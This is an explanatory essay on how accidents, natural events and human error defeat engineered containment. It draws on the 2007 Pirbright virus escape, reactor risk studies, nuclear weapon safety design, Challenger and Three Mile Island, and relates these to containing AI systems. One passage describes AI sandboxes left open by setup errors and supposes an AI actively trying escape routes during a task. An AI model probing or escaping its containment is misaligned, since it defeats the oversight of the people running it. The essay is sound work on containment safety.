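# How accidents, natural disasters and human error defeat engineered containment, and what this means for containing AI

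## What engineered containment is and how it fails without an attacker

Engineered containment means using built barriers and procedures to keep a hazard inside a defined boundary. Nuclear reactors, high-containment laboratories, chemical plants and nuclear weapons all depend on it, and so do the isolated computer systems in which companies train and test artificial intelligence (AI). Attackers sometimes defeat these barriers. The barriers also fail without an attacker, because a river floods, a valve sticks, someone makes a mistake, or a designer assumed something false. The escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a laboratory site in England in 2007 involved nearly all of these causes.

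### The escape from Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and sheep. An epidemic in 2001 cost the British economy $16 billion, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. In 2007 Pirbright, in Surrey, was the only site in the United Kingdom permitted to work with the live virus. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health did research there, and a company, Merial Animal Health, made vaccine. On 3 August that year the Institute's tests confirmed the disease in cattle a few kilometres from Pirbright. In *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, a review for the Prime Minister, Anderson (2008) counted eight infected premises over 58 days and 2,160 slaughtered animals.

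Suspicion fell on Pirbright within a day because the virus was a laboratory strain that scientists did not believe was circulating in nature. Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues (2008), in *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007*, used complete viral genomes to trace the outbreak to that strain. Most of them worked at the Institute, so it matters that an outside laboratory also did the comparison, for Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the Institute's at six. That ties the virus to the site, but a one-position difference is too small to show which tenant it escaped from.

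The most likely route began in Merial's waste. The company grew virus in batches of 6,000 litres, spun out the cell debris in a centrifuge, treated the debris with citric acid and discharged it to a drain. The drain ran across Institute land to a treatment plant more than 50 years old, where caustic soda killed any remaining virus before the liquid went to the sewer. Merial's site director told Spratt that perhaps 10% of the virus stayed in the debris. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on this semi-solid waste, but Spratt calculated that even if it destroyed 99.99% of the virus there, the two batches made that July would have sent a billion infectious units into the drain.

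So containment depended heavily on the pipe, which was in poor condition. A survey found misaligned joints, corrosion and water seeping in, and the stretch that carried Merial's effluent was the worst. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a summary of the workplace safety regulator's investigation, also lists cracked pipes, tree roots growing through them and unsealed manholes.

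The pipe had probably leaked for months or years without starting an outbreak, so Spratt looked for something unusual about July. Exceptionally heavy rain fell on and around the 20th. It could have raised the water table and lifted virus to the surface, or a manhole could have overflowed. Meanwhile, contractors preparing the ground for new laboratories were driving trucks and diggers over the soil above the drain. Cameras recorded about 1,000 vehicle movements on and off the Institute's site in the period when the cattle probably caught the disease. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that some vehicles, probably carrying contaminated soil, took a road past the first infected farm.

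This is the best available account, but it isn't proven. Spratt stressed the lack of experimental evidence of virus in the drain or the soil. The last step looks weakest, because epidemiologists think a contaminated vehicle poses little risk to cattle unless it enters the farm, and the Executive established only that vehicles drove past. But the rival explanations are weaker. For the virus to escape through the air, it had to be released inside a laboratory, two filters in series had to fail, and the wind had to be right. The wind blew towards the farms for an extended period on only one day, 23 July. Merial was running its centrifuge that day, but investigators found no fault in the filters.

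### Why nobody replaced the pipe

Letters about replacing the drains went back to 2003. According to Spratt, progress was slow because the parties were arguing about cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and because plans to redevelop the whole site kept changing what they had to decide.

The arrangement of the site made this easy. A research council owned the land and leased it to the Institute, which sublet part of it to Merial. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected both tenants and was also the Institute's largest customer at Pirbright. A separate agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, and the two inspectorates did not exchange reports. Merial's director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drain, but the Institute's biological safety officer did not know that Merial thought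 so. Anderson found that Defra's regulator knew of the likelihood but was confident that the caustic soda plant would deal with it, and that the department accepted the danger as a "tacit risk" without formally passing it upwards.

Who was at fault remained in dispute, as the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills records. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations after the outbreak, held that an independent regulator would have read Merial's letters about the drains and made sure they were fixed. Defra had assigned less than half of one veterinary official's time to all the laboratories in the top containment category. A Defra official replied that biosecurity was the job of the site's management. Both claims can be true, since more than one party had the power to press for repairs. The committee recommended that every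 shared site identify a "controlling mind", a manager or body answerable for the risks there.

### Barriers and the terms for their failure

A barrier is one physical, technical or procedural layer that must fail before the hazard gets out. Defence in depth means using several barriers, so that no single failure releases the hazard. Pirbright's laboratories did this reasonably well for the air leaving them. Most work with small amounts of virus took place in enclosed safety cabinets, inside rooms kept below outside pressure, with two high-efficiency filters to clean the air before it left.

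The liquid waste also had three barriers on paper: the acid, the pipe and the caustic soda. But the caustic soda was applied at the far end of the pipe, so it could not treat liquid that leaked out on the way. The pipe was the only barrier between half-treated waste and the soil, and it had holes in it. Counting layers therefore overstated the protection, and the regulator made the same mistake when it placed its confidence in the final plant.

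The damage to the pipe was a latent fault, a defect that is already present but goes unnoticed until another event exposes it. Everyone concerned knew that the pipe was old, but it seems not to have had the regular, thorough inspections that would have shown the leaks. An initiating event is the first disturbance in a chain that can end in a release, and at Pirbright the most likely one is the July rain. The same rain got into the treatment system and left the effluent slightly less alkaline than the procedure required. The Institute judged that effluent safe after its usual 24 hours in the tanks, but the episode shows how one storm can strain two barriers at once. When a shared cause actually defeats several barriers, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

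A facility's design basis is the set of events, and their sizes, that its designers intend it to withstand. Surveyors found nothing in Pirbright's pipes that would cause major concern in a standard drainage system, but these pipes had to hold a dangerous virus. An event can also exceed the design basis, as the 2011 tsunami did at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.

A fail-safe device goes to a safe state when it loses power or control. The usual example is a valve that a spring closes when the electricity fails. In September 2006 an outlet valve on one of Pirbright's holding tanks failed unsafely, letting effluent into the sewer before it had spent its full 24 hours in caustic soda. Fail-safe design prevents only some unsafe failures, because even a spring-loaded valve can jam open.

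Nuclear engineers arrange a typical water-cooled reactor's barriers more strictly, one inside another. Working outwards, they are:

1. the ceramic fuel pellet, which traps most of the radioactive material that fission creates;
2. the sealed metal tube, or cladding, around the pellets;
3. the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water;
4. the containment building, usually of steel and thick concrete.

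Radioactive material from the fuel has to get past all four barriers to escape. They are not fully independent, because a long loss of cooling can damage the fuel and its cladding and then threaten the vessel and the building.

A later leak at Pirbright was a small example of defence in depth working. On 19 November 2007, less than two weeks after Merial regained its licence, a faulty valve at its plant again released live virus into the drains. The site had improved the drains by then, and they contained it. Anderson also learned that nobody had told the Institute that Merial was making vaccine again.

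### Kinds of non-adversarial event

A non-adversarial event is a cause of failure that nobody intends. The Health and Safety Executive found no evidence that staff had deliberately breached biosecurity at Pirbright, though Spratt accepted that a determined worker could have carried a little virus out and that any such laboratory would struggle to prevent this. Past storms are a fair guide to future ones, but past attacks are not, because an attacker picks the weakest point and the worst moment, and tries something else after a repair. Precautions against attackers may also do little to prevent non-adversarial failures, and vice versa. Pirbright had a perimeter fence with razor wire and intruder detection, but the virus most probably left in mud on vehicles going out through the gate.

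Non-adversarial events fall into four groups:

- **Natural events** include floods, earthquakes and storms, such as the July rain.
- **Equipment failure** covers parts that break or wear out, such as the corroded pipe and the faulty valves.
- **Operator error** means that someone does the wrong thing or omits the right one. Staff at Pirbright kept incomplete records of the people and vehicles moving around the site, which the Executive classed as a breach of biosecurity.
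- **Errors of design or assumption** occur when people and equipment do what the plan asks of them and the plan is wrong.

The last group caused much of the damage at Pirbright. Merial's licence called for acid treatment that left the virus no longer infectious. Yet Defra had written to the company in 2004 that its treated waste still counted as potentially contaminated and that the pipe had to contain it as far as the treatment plant. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), the Executive even judged that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste.

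The groups overlap (a tree root in a drain is both a natural event and a lapse in maintenance), but they are worth separating because the evidence about them differs so much. Weather services keep long records of rainfall and manufacturers can test valves by the thousand, but nobody has a list of the false assumptions that accidents have not yet exposed.

### The units of failure

Engineers state failure rates in several units, and figures in different units can't be compared directly. A rate per demand is the chance that a device fails when it is needed. A rate per operating hour applies to equipment that runs continuously. A rate per facility-year is the expected number of releases or other accidents at one facility in one year.

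A failure rate per demand can't be compared with a failure rate per operating hour without knowing how often the equipment is used. Take a hypothetical valve that fails once in 1,000 demands and a pump that fails once in 100,000 operating hours. A pump that runs all year works 8,760 hours, so it fails about once in 11 years. If the valve opens five times a year, it fails about once in 200 years, but if it opens ten times a day, it fails between three and four times a year.

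Equipment that waits for an emergency needs a different conversion, because it can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults arise at a small constant rate λ per hour, and staff test the device every T hours and repair any faults they find, the chance that it is not working at a random moment is roughly λT/2. At one fault per 100,000 hours, that chance is about 4.4% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests. Similarly, the longer a drain goes between inspections, the more likely it is to be cracked when the next storm comes.

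To reach a rate per facility-year, analysts multiply the yearly frequency of an initiating event by the chance that each barrier then fails:

releases per facility-year = f × p₁ × p₂

Here f is the frequency of the event, p₁ is the chance that the first barrier fails given the event, and p₂ is the chance that the second fails given the event and the first failure. With a severe storm every two years and chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the result is 0.0005 releases a year, or one in 2,000 years at that site. Across 100 similar sites, there would be one release in 20 years. It matters that these chances are conditional on the event, because the same storm may flood both barriers. If it does, p₂ may be close to 1, and a single site would have a release about once in 20 years.

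Percentages can mislead in the same way. Spratt's figure of 99.99% destruction is a rate per unit of virus, and a billion units survived only because about ten trillion went in. At the Institute, which handled small volumes, the same acid would have left very little. Pirbright's record also looks good or terrible depending on what counts as a failure. In this period it had one known outbreak, two reported valve failures at the treatment plant in 2006, and a pipe that had probably leaked for years.

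### AI systems and the three views of prevention

An AI containment facility, which is not an established kind of building, is any site or computing cluster whose operators intend to keep an AI system and its effects inside a boundary while they train or test it. It may be a large cluster cut off from outside networks, or only a test environment (also called a sandbox), an isolated computing system in which people run a model and measure what it does. The barriers are mostly software settings, access permissions and human approvals. A mistaken setting can open them, as happened in 2026 when setup errors connected AI test environments to the internet. Like a cracked drain, such an error is a non-adversarial event. Unlike virus in a drain, though, an AI system working on a task may actively try whatever routes it finds.

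People who study accidents disagree about how far anyone can prevent failures like Pirbright's. Many reliability engineers think that analysts can calculate the chance of failure and make it as small as society requires. On this view, somebody needed to do Spratt's calculation before the outbreak and act on it. Sociologists and students of organisations doubt that calculation settles the question. Some argue that sufficiently complex systems will have accidents whatever their managers do, and others that a well-run organisation can avoid them. The years of letters about the pipe are relevant to both arguments. A third view is that people should reduce the hazard itself, so that less depends on the barriers. Spratt took this approach in his interim advice that Pirbright's laboratories should not work with infectious virus unless they had completely inactivated their waste before it entered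 the pipe.

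## The case that containment failure can be calculated and made rare

Spratt estimated how much live virus had entered the Pirbright drain, which nobody had measured, by multiplying a few quantities that people knew or could guess. Probabilistic risk assessment applies the same idea to accidents. Analysts combine the rates of equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as storms to calculate how often a facility will have a serious accident.

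The argument for calculating the risk of a serious release is that such releases are too rare to count, but the failures that lead to them are fairly common. Staff at a nuclear plant can start a pump a few thousand times and record how often it fails to start. If a release requires several such failures at once, analysts can multiply their rates to estimate the very low rate of a release, and see which changes would lower it further.

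### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event and follows what could happen next. Take a hypothetical reactor that loses its normal cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. It has two backup pumps, and either can cool the core alone. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. If both fail, the fuel melts, and the containment building then lets the radioactive material out one time in ten. The tree branches at each pump and again at the building, and the analyst multiplies along each path:

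| What happens after the cooling loss | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| First pump fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both pumps fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Both pumps fail, containment fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The four frequencies add up to 0.1, because every loss of cooling must end in one of these ways. The bottom row is the release, at once in a million years. The bottom two rows together give the frequency of core damage, once in 100,000 years. A real tree has many more branches, and several paths may end in core damage. The analyst adds up the frequencies of those paths, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains.

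A fault tree shows where a figure like the pump's 1 in 100 comes from by working backwards from the failure to its causes. Suppose the pump delivers no water if its motor fails to start (4 times in 1,000 demands), if someone left a valve shut after maintenance (3 in 1,000), if debris blocks the intake (1 in 1,000) or if it has no electricity (2 in 1,000). Any one of these stops the water, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate and adds their chances, which is accurate enough when the chances are small. The total is 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.

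Loss of electricity has its own branch, in which the pump loses power only if its main supply fails (1 in 50) and its diesel generator also fails to start (1 in 10). The analyst joins these two failures with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities, which gives the 2 in 1,000. The tree continues downwards until it reaches parts and actions simple enough for someone to have counted their failures.

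The estimate of one release in a million years assumes that all the failures are independent. Common-cause failures violate that assumption, and they have been a problem for the method from the beginning.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the US Atomic Energy Commission had fault trees, it relied on expert opinion to estimate the probability of a severe reactor accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a loss of cooling water, followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew or would ever know the exact figure.

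In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission paid for a proper calculation, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the work in January 1975, published it that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The study took three years, 70 person-years of effort and about $4 million. Many of its methods came from the Department of Defense and NASA.

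Rasmussen's team looked for every way the fuel could melt, since only melting could release a large amount of radioactivity. They found two broad kinds of accident. In one, a pipe breaks and lets the cooling water out, and the emergency cooling then fails. In the other, a "transient", such as a power cut, requires the reactor to shut down, but it fails to do so or the heat that the fuel goes on producing is not removed. The team estimated the probability of each sequence and added them up, which gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

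They then estimated how many people a core melt would harm by combining the size of the release, the weather and the number of people downwind in 140,000 different ways. By their figures, most core melts would kill nobody, and the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths was 1 in 100 million per plant per year. The largest accident they reported would kill 3,300 people and had a chance of about 1 in a billion. That is a thousand times lower than the experts guessed in 1957 for an accident of about the same size.

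These numbers had a political use. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's history of the project, acknowledges that some officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The project's executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes, dam failures and hurricanes, and said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American city. But its charts counted only deaths soon after the accident. A later table gave a further estimate of about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, from an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year.

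Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review. NRC (1979) attributes the decision to letters from Congressman Morris Udall and others. The seven reviewers, under the physicist Harold Lewis, held a wide range of views about nuclear safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method of event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use it more. They were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They found that data were often lacking, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and readers could hardly follow a calculation through Rasmussen's report. They also found that its executive summary described the contents poorly.

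Rasmussen's team had said that its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. The main finding of Lewis and colleagues was that such error bounds were in general "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They also could not tell whether the estimates themselves were too high or too low, because the team had made mistakes in both directions. It had probably underestimated common-cause failures, but it had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

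Industry researchers were more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which reviews the Lewis findings alongside earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that WASH-1400 probably overstated the risk considerably, and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. Even in that worst case, there would be no more than about one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. Such confidence is hard to justify, because American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt, when Rasmussen's team finished. Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's colleagues, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate far below those that experience had already ruled out.

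The NRC tried to meet these objections in its next large study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, which covers five American plants one by one. For two of them it also includes accidents that begin with outside events. This mattered because Lewis and colleagues had not believed WASH-1400's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. The analysts also began using a formal procedure to collect expert judgments where data were missing on the most important issues, and they carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* traces this procedure to criticisms by the Lewis group and by a later committee under Herbert Kouts, a former member of that group.

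Suppose experts on the hypothetical reactor agree only that each pump fails somewhere between once in 30 demands and once in 300, and that the two pumps are equally good. The chance that both fail then lies between 1 in 900 and 1 in 90,000. The estimate of one release in a million years becomes a range from one in 90,000 years to one in 9 million. This range is less impressive than a single figure, but it is closer to what the analysts know. It still covers only the failures they thought of. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to prove that a tree is complete, and asking more experts does not remove that problem.

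### Strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapons designers faced the same shortage of data and dealt with it differently. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down on its parachute with little damage, but the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch that happened to be set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. An engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory later pointed out that short circuits and human error had turned on the same kind of switch in other bombs. As at Pirbright, counting the barriers would have greatly overstated the protection.

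In 1968 Carl Walske, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, set numerical safety standards for nuclear weapons that are still essentially in force. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* quotes them. In normal conditions, a weapon that hasn't received the arming signal must have no more than a one in a billion chance of a nuclear detonation over its lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. Because the second limit takes the accident as given, it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often bombers crash. Thirty accidents at that limit would carry a total chance of a nuclear detonation of about 3 in 100,000.

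Nobody could show that existing weapons met these standards. A new safety department at Sandia concluded that too few weapons had been through accidents, and that the possible accidents were too varied, for statistics to help. So its engineers burned and crushed components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers filled a room with charred boards to persuade their managers, and within two years they had a new design philosophy.

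The central idea is to make the weapon behave predictably even in an accident nobody foresaw. A barrier surrounds the parts that could cause a detonation and keeps stray electricity away from them. The arming signal must pass through a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that stays in its safe position if an accident destroys it. The switch lets the signal through only after receiving one complicated pattern of pulses, which designers choose because a fire or crash is unlikely to produce it. The weapon doesn't store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.

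A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part that is essential for detonation and that fails early. It may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong link and the barrier give way. By the time the protection fails, the weapon can no longer detonate. Engineers can test in a furnace whether the weak link fails first as the parts heat up, and they don't have to know how often bombs burn or how hot the fire will be.

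Designers calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of independent safety subsystems. Laboratory tests cannot easily show that a device fails only once in a million accidents, but they can show a rate of one in a thousand. Two independent subsystems with that rate would both fail in one accident in a million, and three would all fail in one in a billion. To keep the subsystems independent, designers can make one strong link respond to a code from the crew and another to the motion of the intended flight. Weaver concedes that this independence becomes harder to ensure as weapons become more complex.

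No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but this is weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because the armed forces adopted it slowly. Only half of the American stockpile had it in 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia first recommended it. The great majority of the accidents involved older weapons without it, and luck played a large part in the outcome at Goldsboro. The furnace tests are better evidence because they support each step in the argument, although nobody can test the final figure.

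### The airliner record

Unlike reactors and weapons, airlines have a very low failure rate that can be measured by counting accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. Single years vary a lot, so the five-year figures are more useful. From 2021 to 2025, airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. The recent rate is based on about 30 fatal accidents, enough to show that it is roughly right.

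Part of the explanation is that there are tens of millions of flights a year, so even a rare fault turns up somewhere quite soon, and airlines everywhere can learn from it. Airlines also report problems that have not yet caused an accident. Reports of satellite-navigation jamming in IATA's incident database rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, so regulators have warning of the hazard while aircraft still have other ways to navigate.

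When an accident happens, an international convention obliges the state concerned to investigate it. The findings inform changes to aircraft, airports and procedures. In several recent accidents, for example, rigid structures near runways made the damage worse and probably turned survivable crashes into fatal ones. The remedy is to remove these structures or replace them with ones that break on impact.

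How much each of these contributes is harder to establish. Airlines on IATA's register of audited carriers had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55, but this may be because careful airlines are more willing to be audited. States completed only 63% of the investigation reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate. Yet Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate and more accidents per flight than the world average. Investigation surely helps, but it can't fully explain why accident rates differ.

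Aviation's accident rate per flight also has to be converted to a rate per year before it can be compared with a containment facility's. An airliner that flies five times a day makes 1,825 flights a year. At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, it would have one in about 3,000 years of service. That rate is impressively low for a machine full of fuel at 10,000 metres, but it is higher than Rasmussen's estimate for a core melt, and hundreds of times higher than the rate of release in the pump example. Aviation shows that engineers and regulators can greatly reduce a failure rate when they have plenty of failures to learn from. The operators of a facility whose first serious release would be a catastrophe can learn this way only from smaller failures.

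### The two estimates for the space shuttle

NASA had smaller failures to learn from and misread them. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket had let hot gas through. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

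Estimates based on past failures were close to the engineers' estimates. NASA's range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors and extra care, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible, but probably not 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, whereas the shuttle did, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

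Engineers sometimes disagreed with each other too. Engineers at the main engines' manufacturer put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman was even more worried that NASA treated warnings in its flight record as evidence of safety. The seals had eroded on earlier flights, in one case through a third of their radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others. NASA did the same with cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American airliners, counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only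 a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment can fairly say that NASA did not use their method. NASA officials had said they preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities for flights with a crew, and a fault tree based on the rocket record could not have produced 1 in 100,000. Still, the episode shows how easily an organisation can assign a machine a reassuringly low probability of failure and then believe it. A real risk assessment also contains hundreds of judgments, and the people who make them may work for the organisation that wants a low estimate.

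### Using the method to rank weaknesses

Many defenders therefore put less weight on the final number and argue that a risk assessment is mainly useful for showing which weaknesses matter most. In the pump example, suppose the staff adopt a checklist that stops anyone leaving a valve shut after maintenance. Each pump's failure rate falls from 10 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, and because the calculation multiplies this rate by itself, releases fall by about half. This achieves as much as halving the chance that the containment building fails, and is presumably far cheaper. Removing every loss of electrical power would cut releases by only about a third. These comparisons hold even if the reactor loses its cooling ten times as often as the analyst thought, because that mistake affects every path equally.

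The history of WASH-1400 supports this reply. Lewis and colleagues distrusted its absolute figures but praised it for identifying which kinds of accident mattered most. Transients, small leaks of cooling water and human error contributed a good deal of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, a transient at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a leak through a stuck valve. The operators misunderstood the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A single accident reveals little about the accuracy of the one in 20,000 figure, but this one supports the ranking because it involved a transient, a small leak and human error.

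Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC generally avoid using absolute probabilities for parts of a plant unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. They thought drawing the trees would show how accidents could develop even without those probabilities. The NRC now regulates using both calculated probabilities and engineers' qualitative judgment.

However, a mistake that affects only some paths can change their ranking. The Union of Concerned Scientists has objected that American plant studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. If so, money will go to hardware when training or simpler procedures would do more good. Analysts also can't rank a path they leave out. At Pirbright, a tree built on the assumption that the drain was sound would have led analysts to focus on the acid and the caustic soda while the pipe kept leaking.

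A plant's owner can use ranking to decide what to repair first, but not to decide whether the plant is safe enough to run once the repairs are done. For that, regulators need an absolute figure to compare with their numerical targets, and that figure is the part of the method that Lewis and colleagues trusted least.

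## The dispute over whether complex facilities must have accidents

Lewis and his colleagues distrusted calculated accident rates partly because nobody can prove that an event tree includes every route to an accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some facilities have so many hidden connections that small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody had listed, however well the facilities are managed. He called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from the facility's structure.

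According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island. He decided that the usual explanations, a faulty machine or a careless operator, didn't go deep enough.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, from shortly after 2000, explains the theory through two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which a facility has when its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm another, so a fault in the first step can show up in the second. Other signs of interactive complexity are parts packed close together, one part that serves several purposes, and instruments that measure a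 condition only indirectly. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect on steps near the end.

Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. The process can't wait, its steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, find a substitute or reverse a decision. The two properties are separate, as Perrow's examples show:

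| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, nuclear weapons |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow argues that only facilities that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others, are especially prone to what he calls system accidents, in which several failures interact unexpectedly and the result spreads. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail disastrously, but it is simple enough for engineers to understand how. Universities are complex and often produce surprises, but there is usually time to work around a problem, for example by finding another lecturer. Perrow accepts that far more accidents come from the failure of a single component, and that people could prevent those.

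Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns. Perrow objects that each safeguard is another part that can fail and can interact with the existing parts. Going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of pairs that could interact from 45 to 190.

Adding a backup can make a different kind of accident more likely. In a hypothetical tank, a relief valve must open when the pressure rises and close again afterwards. It fails to open once in every 100 times it is needed, and once in every 50 it opens and then sticks open. Adding a second identical valve that fails independently cuts the chance that neither opens to 1 in 10,000. But both valves normally open each time, so the chance that at least one sticks open and drains the tank almost doubles, to about 1 in 25. Reliability engineers can calculate this trade-off and choose accordingly, but Perrow's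 argument is about interactions that nobody has thought to calculate.

Backups can also make people bolder. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise much of Perrow's theory but agree with him on this point. The *Challenger* booster had a second rubber seal behind the first, which helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

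### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

Perrow's central case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's own water from boiling. No instrument showed directly how much water covered the core, so the operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer.

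The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI reconstructed what happened. Workers were clearing a blockage in one of the machines that purify the feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the air system that controlled the machines' valves, and the valves closed. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, and two seconds later the turbine shut down automatically. The reactor's water heated and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam and water. At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Everything after the first fault had so far gone as the designers intended, but the fuel was still producing about 6% of its former heat.

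At 13 seconds the pressure was low enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A control panel light showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was now off, but it did not show the valve's position. The operators assumed the valve had closed.

Meanwhile, three emergency pumps had started, to replace the lost feedwater. A closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier, and the Commission could not establish whether anyone had reopened them afterward. An operator opened them eight minutes into the accident. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

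Two minutes into the accident, as the pressure fell, two emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor system. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, which the operators took to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres a minute. Soon the remaining water was boiling in the core, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The level there kept rising as the reactor emptied, and the operators drained off still more water.

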